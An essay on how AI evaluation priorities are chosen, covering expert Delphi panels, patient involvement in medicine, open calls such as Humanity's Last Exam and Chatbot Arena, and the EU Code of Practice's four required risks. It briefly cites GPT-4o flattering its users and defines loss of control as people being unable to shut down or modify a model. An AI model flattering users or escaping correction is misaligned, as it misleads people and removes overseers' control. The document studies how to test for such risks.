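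Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk. They publish their code so that others can change the sorting. One of the manipulation benchmarks, SocialHarmBench, is by a group that includes their senior author.

Their dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the formula is:

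score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and a weaker model has 60 and 20. With *w* at 0, only safety counts, and the strong model wins by 80 to 60. With *w* at 1, only capability counts, and it counts against a model, so the strong model loses by 40 to 80. The order flips when *w* passes about 0.29. Users can see this happen, but they may not see what the score leaves out. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

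### Who wrote the reference lists

What counts as missing from evaluations depends on the list they are compared against. Reuel and colleagues took their seven impacts from a 2023 taxonomy whose lead author, Irene Solaiman, is also a co-author of their study. They note that no taxonomy of social impacts is widely accepted, and say they rejected some others as too detailed and some as too broad. They also left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as effects on inequality and trust. Their overall averages give all seven impacts equal weight, so a report on a model's training costs counts as much as one on its racial bias.

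Experts wrote the EU's list, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over how much the list should focus on extreme risks. Anka Reuel, the first author of the social-impact study, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes its list of capabilities and propensities as "non-exhaustive" and treats them as potential sources of risk, so a company does not have to test for each one. Prandi and colleagues used 13 of the 14 listed capabilities, all but the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

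The two lists overlap on bias but differ on much else. The seven social impacts leave out bioweapons, and the Code's capabilities and propensities leave out carbon emissions and moderators' working conditions. The same tests could therefore make a company look diligent by one list and negligent by the other. Neither list names sycophancy, so OpenAI could have covered every item on both in April 2025 and still released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The EuroSafeAI index does include a benchmark for flattery, which the team filed under manipulation.

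A developer that writes its own list of risks can evaluate everything on the list and still leave out important risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the published safety policies of 12 developers. Nine of them monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most developers did not explain why they had included some risks and excluded others. An outside list reveals those exclusions, but not the risks that its own writers overlooked. Almost all of the 12 scored zero for having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

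## Expert panels, and what changed when medicine added patients

Experts wrote both of the lists that researchers used to find gaps in AI testing. Asking experts is also the obvious remedy when a developer's own list looks too short, but the resulting list depends on which experts take part and how their opinions are combined.

### How the Delphi method works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wanted estimates from military experts without holding a meeting, where people tend to follow the most senior or confident speaker. Their Delphi method replaced the meeting with questionnaires. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits their 1963 paper, among others, with the core principles of structured elicitation: repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A typical study has five steps:

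1. The organizers choose a panel. They decide who counts as an expert, and they usually write the list of items to rate.
2. Each panellist rates the items alone and gives reasons.
3. The organizers show everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names.
4. Each panellist keeps or changes their ratings.
5. The organizers repeat the process until they reach a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds, a set level of agreement, or ratings that have stopped moving.

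The feedback helps when panellists disagree because they understood a question differently or overlooked something. It can also pull them towards the majority for no good reason. Anonymity reduces that pressure, but panellists can still see that they are outnumbered.

Averages can hide what a panel thinks. Suppose ten panellists rate, from 1 to 5, how much testing effort two risks deserve.

| Risk (invented ratings) | Ratings | Mean | Median | Ratings within one point of the median |
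|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leaks | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-replication | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 of 10 |

An organizer who looked only at the averages would give both risks moderate effort, although nobody on the panel wants moderate effort for self-replication. Because the panel is so divided, a single invitation can also decide the result. The median for self-replication falls to 1 if one of the people who answered 5 drops out, and rises to 5 if one of the people who answered 1 does.

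### 272 experts rank 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions.

The experts rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Between rounds they saw charts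 of everyone's answers, along with the written comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments.

These five risks came out as the most severe if companies and governments take no extra precautions:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
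| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close for the order to mean much. The probabilities are likely too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did.

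This ranking would be hard to turn into an evaluation suite. An AI race and the centralization of power depend on what companies and governments do, so nobody can measure them by testing a model. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk.

The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. When the organizers asked everyone to pick their three biggest concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% chose the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity, perhaps partly because the severity scale had no column for psychological harm.

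The team set a formal test for consensus but applied it only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to equal the median. That share is given as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement.

Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The panel judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but belonging to either group did not qualify anyone to join the panel.

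### A ranking with no privacy in it

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, some of them from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted to find out which research deserved funding. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. They surveyed the participants only once, so nobody saw anyone else's reasons or revised an answer.

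Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of harms that kill over 100 people or cost over $10 billion. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25.

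Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the score would have dropped to about 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. The evidence is better for research on detecting hidden capabilities, which ranked sixth, because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

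O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability, including all 20 areas under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. The team had spread its invitations fairly evenly across subjects and later contacted 45 more people to fill thinly covered categories, but few respondents rated these subjects. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science. A reader of the final ranking could easily conclude that experts consider privacy research unimportant, when hardly any of them had rated it.

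### Linking a test score to a risk

Experts can also estimate what a test result means for real-world risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, describe a two-hour workshop about Cybench, a benchmark made of puzzles from hacking competitions. They told cybersecurity experts to assume that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance with an AI model that could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder.

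The team used a variant of Delphi called the IDEA protocol, in which people discuss their first estimates openly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, then revise them. The organizers then average the answers without requiring agreement. For each of five puzzles, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to talk and two and a half to revise. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the team excluded two experts who had misunderstood what was asked.

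The experts worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. The fastest human team had taken just over four hours to solve one of the puzzles. The three remaining experts in one group put the criminals' chances at 55% or 60% if a model could solve it, while the two in the other group both said 33%. The average is about 48%, though none of the five gave that estimate. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion. That expert may have been persuaded by a good argument or influenced by the other two, who had already said 55% and 60%.

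The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems that a puzzle leaves out. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not resolve the disagreement, and recommended tests closer to the real activity, such as comparing how well people do with and without an AI model. Five people can't establish how dangerous a model is, but these five identified which kind of test to build next, and averaging their answers would have hidden that result.

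SaferAI later extended this approach to whole attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In an invented example, ten groups each try ten attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $16 million.

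The experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses. The team suggests using the largest sources of uncertainty in such a model to decide which evaluations to build, which would be more disciplined than asking people what worries them. But they don't claim the method works for diffuse risks such as disruption to the labour market, and a body that relied on it alone would favour harms with a clear chain of events. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper on cyberattacks, AI models with invented expert personas made estimates alongside the human panel.

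None of these publications reports a change to any developer's or government's evaluation suite. O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly for funders, and the Cybench workshop was a pilot. Experts have had more direct influence in the EU, where independent experts chaired the drafting of the code of practice.

### How fatigue became an outcome in arthritis trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they decide what a trial should measure. A drug for rheumatoid arthritis might reduce swelling without making daily life easier, and two trials that measure different things are hard to compare. Specialists therefore agree on core outcome sets, minimum lists of what every trial of treatments for a condition should measure and report.

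In the early 1990s, OMERACT, an international group that works on outcomes in rheumatology, helped establish such a set for rheumatoid arthritis. It included tender and swollen joints, pain, physical function and blood tests for inflammation. Several of these measures drew on patients' own reports, but professionals had chosen the list. In 2002 OMERACT invited patients to its conference for the first time, and they told the researchers that fatigue was a major part of the disease that trials were neglecting. Researchers then found several questionnaires that could measure fatigue well enough. In 2006 the conference endorsed measuring fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis trials whenever possible, in addition to the original set.

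Patients pointed out a gap in what the professionals measured, even though the professionals had enough expertise and data. The researchers established that fatigue mattered before they decided how to measure it. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a risk has to be measurable before the company will track it.

### Comparing patients' priorities with actual trials

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose questions for medical research. Each partnership covers one condition and starts with an open survey, so participants aren't limited to a list that researchers wrote. Staff combine similar questions and remove those that research has already answered. A public vote cuts the list to 30 or fewer. Small groups then discuss and rank the remaining questions at a workshop with neutral facilitators. The groups change members at least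 once between rounds, and everyone then agrees on a top ten.

Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with actual research. The partnerships mentioned 126 treatments in their priorities. The comparison used random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial clinical trials that were registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruited patients in the UK. The table includes corrections that Crowe and colleagues published six months later.

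| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, exercise, psychological therapy, diet, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Profit explains part of the difference, since companies need trials to sell drugs and no one holds a patent on exercise. But researchers with no product to sell also studied drugs about twice as often as the partnerships asked for drug research. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some of the patients' questions never occur to researchers, and that drug trials are easier to design and interpret than trials of therapy or social care. The asthma partnership, for example, listed breathing exercises. The chair of a national group of respiratory researchers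 said the subject would never have emerged without the partnership, and a trial of the exercises later received funding.

The comparison has weaknesses. Patients and clinicians chose together, so the percentages don't show what patients alone would have picked. Removing questions that research has already answered may also lower the share of drugs, because researchers have studied drugs so much. Some research on other treatments isn't done as registered trials, so the sample may have missed it. Iain Chalmers, a co-author, also helped found the Alliance.

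Other studies support this. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* looked at research on people on or nearing dialysis and found that only about 20% of it addressed their top ten priorities. Almost no research addressed four of the ten. *A National Survey Comparing Patients' and Transplant Professionals' Research Priorities* describes an earlier exercise on kidney transplants in which patients and professionals both wanted better long-term results, but patients gave more weight to fair access and professionals to technical matters such as antibodies that attack the new organ.

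The choice of panel matters even among professionals. In *A European Research Agenda for Somatic Symptom Disorders*, a Delphi study on disorders with persistent physical symptoms, experts who treated patients reached consensus on developing personalized treatments, while those who only did research did not. The median ratings differed modestly, at 7 and 6.

### Objections to asking patients

Many researchers were sceptical of the James Lind Alliance when it began. A common worry about such panels is that patients don't know enough science to judge what is worth studying. The partnerships address this by letting patients propose any question, while specialists check whether research has already answered it and clinicians take part in the ranking. Similarly, patients didn't have to design the fatigue questionnaires.

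The patients who attend a workshop may also not be typical. They are likely to have more time, confidence and education than most people with the same disease, and some belong to charities that receive money from drug companies. The partnerships record details such as voters' age and gender, which helps show who is missing but doesn't recruit them. Expert panels have the same problem. About one in ten of the researchers invited to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues took part, and they left privacy and fairness almost unrated.

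Nobody has shown that patients' priorities lead to better health, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Crowe and colleagues found that the partnerships wanted different research, and they note that some partnerships have been much better than others at getting it funded. That is good evidence that research priorities depend on who sets them, but little evidence that the new priorities produce better treatments. The case for including patients therefore rests partly on legitimacy, because they have to live with the results.

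### Harms nobody has lived through

People who use chatbots every day are probably AI's closest equivalent to arthritis patients. They can report flattery, emotional dependence or bad advice from direct experience. In April 2025, feedback from ChatGPT's users helped expose a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. People turned down for a job or a loan by an AI system also have relevant experience, even if they never used the system.

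Nobody has lived through a pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI, so a panel of ordinary people would have no special knowledge of what to test for. Experts have little evidence to draw on either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity panels can use decades of recorded attacks, while panels on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that never happened. It recommends including weapons and biodefence experts as well as biosecurity specialists, and training them all to judge their own uncertainty. Unlike the James Lind Alliance, which can publish every question it considers, such a panel may have to keep its discussions secret, because a detailed account of which attacks would work could help someone carry one out.

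Public involvement could still help with the part of the decision that depends on values. A person who can't judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen can have a reasonable view on how to split a testing budget between that danger and everyday harms. Patients make similar trade-offs, but they usually know at least one side from experience. Members of the public weighing a rare catastrophe would depend on experts' estimates of how likely it is, which are the estimates experts disagree on most.

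## Humanity's Last Exam and other open calls

An open call accepts test material from people who would not be invited onto an expert panel, so it could bring up risks that no panel thought of. The best-known open call in AI testing produced Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, created it because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU.

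### How 70,000 attempts became 2,500 questions

The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The questions include translating an inscription on a Roman tombstone and working out how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports.

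Contributors first had to write questions that the AI models of the day, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, got wrong. Every model had to miss a question with a short exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, which left 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organizers and trained experts approved 2,500 questions for the public exam. They kept a separate private set to detect models that do well only on the published questions.

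The models therefore eliminated over 80% of the attempts before any reviewer saw them. (Some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, because the organizers encouraged people to adjust questions that a model got right by faulty reasoning.)

The organizers' rules had already narrowed the exam. They required answers short enough to grade automatically and banned open-ended questions, subjective interpretation and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) add in *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier and fuller version of the paper, that questions had to be in English and that reviewers were to score questions about ethics as 0.

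These rules are reasonable for an academic exam, and publishing hard questions about weapons could be dangerous. But a contributor worried about bioweapons, flattery or manipulation had no way to make the exam test for them. The ban also helps explain why, as noted earlier, Prandi and colleagues found only 17 questions on weapons in six benchmarks that included Humanity's Last Exam.

Contributors had more influence over the subjects within those limits, although the organizers wanted to emphasize mathematics as a test of reasoning. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. Part of the reason may be that mathematicians found the rules easiest to satisfy, since a maths problem can be new and very hard and still have one short answer.

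### Questions that defeat models because the answer is wrong

Every model will usually fail a question whose official answer is wrong, so keeping only the questions that models fail raises the proportion of faulty ones. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 40 of which have wrong official answers. If the models solve 800 of the 960 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, 200 questions remain, and the faulty share rises from 4% to 20%.

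Human reviewers could have removed many of these errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to fully check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The prizes also rewarded people for writing questions that the models got wrong.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agents on the exam. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues (2025) reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. They blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. Metacelsus, a commenter on the audit, cited a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element.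 Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. Questions like this test the ability to spot a trick more than an understanding of chemistry.

The organizers also reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question to which at least one expert objected raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argued that several experts should check each question, because one reviewer may not know of an old paper that proves the question's author right. They also pointed out that some answers came from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search might not confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

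Using several reviewers is the fairer method, and it explains much of the difference between the two figures. The point about unpublished experiments is weaker, because the organizers describe the exam's answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the whole public exam, a rate they say is similar to that of other well-known benchmarks. They have paid people to report errors and plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had checked, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

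GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the final 2,500 questions and o1 scored 8%, partly because the organizers had removed questions that these models could answer. DeepSeek R1, which was not used to filter questions, scored 8.5% on the text-only ones, which suggests that the exam was also hard for other models of that generation. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. By February 2026 the best score on the public leaderboard was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), and developers have released much stronger models since. If all the disputed answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%, so small differences near that level would mean little.

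Tung Nguyen, a contributor, told Texas A&M (2026) that the exam was one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence. The organizers are more cautious, writing that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions but would not on its own show that a model could do independent research.

### Letting participants choose the subject

Some projects let participants choose the subject of a test. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, runs Weval, an open platform where anyone can build an evaluation on any subject. CIP co-founder Divya Siddarth argues in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* that a few clever people in a few places cannot write tests for every use of AI, and that people who work with these systems know about failures that laboratories never see.

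CIP's year in review, *Democracy and AI*, describes three projects. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP worked with the Sri Lankan organization Factum and grassroots groups to test models on practical questions about voting and civic life. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. CIP developed a second evaluation, covering suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms, with mental health professionals and the Human Line Project. In the third project, the organization SimPPL used Weval to test models on reproductive and maternal health in India.

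The Sri Lankan test is the clearest example of a gap that a general benchmark would miss. A model can know a lot about elections and still be useless to someone trying to vote in a particular town. It is less clear whether any developer acted on these results. OpenAI's 2026 tests cover some of the same mental health problems, but the overlap alone doesn't show that Weval influenced them.

CIP's other project, Global Dialogues, asks thousands of people around the world how they use AI and how it affects them, with AI tools helping to run the discussions. CIP publishes the data and wants people to use it for policy and new benchmarks. The data could give a developer a much broader list of concerns, but someone still has to turn each concern into a test, and a developer has to decide to run it.

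Singapore's government tried a more structured approach in late 2024, when its digital agency, IMDA, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organized a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) explains that most testing for bias focuses on North America and Western Europe. IMDA brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, and 308 people from seven countries took part online.

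Before the exercise, the experts discussed nine kinds of bias, based largely on BBQ, an American benchmark. They then voted on which mattered most in their countries, and could also add their own.

| Country | Top three concerns, in order |
|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race and ethnicity |
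| Malaysia | Race and ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race and ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

India's first choice, caste, was not on the organizers' list or among BBQ's nine categories. The Vietnamese experts wanted to test for bias against younger people, because Vietnamese culture gives older people more respect. A benchmark that tested only for bias against older people would miss this.

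Voting also created gaps. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, and neither got its own category in the exercise, although BBQ covers both. Participants could still have raised them under a fifth category for country-specific concerns. A group that is small or unpopular everywhere may never win such a vote, even if models treat its members badly.

The participants tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and wrote prompts as ordinary users would. Annotators accepted 1,335 examples of biased answers from the in-person exercise. Participants got 86.1% of them with a single prompt, though IMDA had awarded extra points for using fewer prompts. Prompts in Asian languages produced 69.4% of the examples. The models' safeguards might be weaker in those languages, but IMDA notes that the participants' language skills also affected the result. The figures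 don't show how often the models are biased in normal use, because participants were looking for bias and submitted only the answers they thought were biased.

IMDA planned to use the examples to build benchmarks for the region. The developers agreed to the exercise, but it is unclear whether any of them changed a model afterwards. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the second exercise, in which over 80 people from 14 countries tested whether AI apps leak private data instead of testing for bias. They worked through seven set challenges and found that apps tended to leak data sooner in languages they had not been tuned for. The Indian experts could add caste in 2024 only because IMDA had already decided to test for bias that year.

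### How laboratories gained an advantage in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has a much larger crowd. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site, which its operators now call Arena, combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking players who haven't all faced each other. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that A wins is:

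P(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into scores, typically above 1,000 for good ones. These scores became very influential in the industry and the press.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, when no academic laboratory tested any privately.

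This gives a company an advantage even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company that enters one version will get its true score on average, but the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high, on average. Further votes after release would shrink a lucky lead, but a company that tests versions with real differences can also pick the one that voters like most.

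Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Companies also gained data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

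The operators rejected these conclusions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than expected statistical noise. It adds that any company can enter as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that large laboratories enter more because they develop more models. The operators also said, in a statement reported by The Decoder, that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

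They are right that the two copies' scores were statistically indistinguishable. But random noise is what lets a company raise its published score by entering many versions and publishing the best, so this reply doesn't answer the main criticism. An open policy also helps only the companies that know about it. The argument about preferences is weak because users had also rated OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o well.

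Singh and many of her co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. Their affiliation is a reason to check their interpretation, but their main proposals would also apply to Cohere. They wanted the site to publish every score permanently, limit private versions to perhaps three at a time, and show models to users more fairly.

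The laboratories gained influence through the number of versions they entered, the data they received and their control over which scores the public saw, even though they didn't write the voters' prompts. An open call can therefore favour the companies it ranks even when its participants are honest.

### What more participants add

Quadrupling the number of votes roughly halves the random error in a score, but it doesn't remove the effect of a preference that most voters share. If people tend to choose confident or flattering answers, the score will reflect that tendency however many votes are collected.

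Coverage also depended more on whether contributors could change what was tested than on how many contributors there were. Nearly 1,000 people gave Humanity's Last Exam a wide range of academic questions, but none of them could add a test for bias or manipulation. By contrast, a few Indian experts added caste to Singapore's exercise over two online workshops.

Small groups, however, have a weaker claim to represent anyone. Singapore's in-person exercise had an average of six experts per country, so a handful of people set the priorities for all of India. The people who respond to open calls, like those who join patient panels, are rarely typical. A call in English for graduate-level questions will mostly reach academics. Weval is open to everyone, but its published examples relied on organizations that already had expertise and local contacts.

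Participants also have little say over what happens to their work. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam got credit and sometimes money, but the organizers set the rules and approved the questions. Arena's users vote for free, and Singh and colleagues found that commercial laboratories benefited most. CIP and IMDA gave people more control over what a test covered, but neither could make a developer run the test before releasing a model, or delay the release if the model failed.

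## The EU Code of Practice and its four required risks

Lawmakers, unlike the organizers of open calls, can require a developer to test for a risk. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

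The Act leaves the details of what a proper evaluation involves to a Code of Practice, which applies until European standards bodies write formal standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on July 10, 2025. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but CSET expects those that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

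### Who wrote the list

The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, first planned to work in private. It opened the process after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary in September 2024. More than two thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% were from industry, and 4% were from companies that build the models.

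Participants in four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, commented on drafts written by independent chairs and vice-chairs. Nine of the chairs and vice-chairs were responsible for the safety chapter, which lists the risks. They included Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, and Anka Reuel. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, one of the others had co-founded Britain's AI Security Institute, another had worked there early on, and a third came from GovAI. Several of the nine therefore knew the research on catastrophic risks well, which probably influenced which risks they considered essential.

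The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Office selected the chairs, gave them legal advice and reserved some control over the list of risks. In a note in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every company, including those that don't sign, so parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines.

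### From six risks to four

The list of risks that every signatory had to assess became shorter in the second draft and again in the third.

| Version | Required risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; large-scale discrimination | The dispute at this stage was mainly about the six |
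| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories had to consider "additional risks", such as privacy violations and child sexual abuse material |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Discrimination joined privacy and abuse material on a list for "potential consideration" |
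| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic |

The drafters kept automated AI research as part of the risk that people lose control of AI, but they dropped discrimination from the required risks. In the second draft, discrimination still covered cases such as many employers using the same biased model, though not deliberate misuse. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say that draft demoted discrimination, but the draft lists it among the five required risks. They also welcome the final Code for no longer ranking systemic risks. This praise is too generous, because signatories must still treat four risks as systemic but can argue about whether others are.

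The Code's second draft gave the criteria for choosing the risks. It favored harms that spread quickly, set off other harms, are hard to reverse, or can be caused by only a few people. It also applied three practical tests: major international frameworks had to recognize the risk, the model's developer had to be able to assess it, and existing work had to show that at least part of it could be measured.

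The last test resembles OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, but it doesn't explain why the drafters dropped discrimination, which had passed all three tests in December. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years. By March, however, the drafters were reading the Act's definition of systemic risk more strictly.

### What signatories must do

The final text, which vice-chair Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website, defines the four "specified" risks as follows:

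- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model helps cause an attack or accident, for example by making weapons easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

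For each of the four risks, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, runs state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal problems that a fixed benchmark would miss. The company must also define measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

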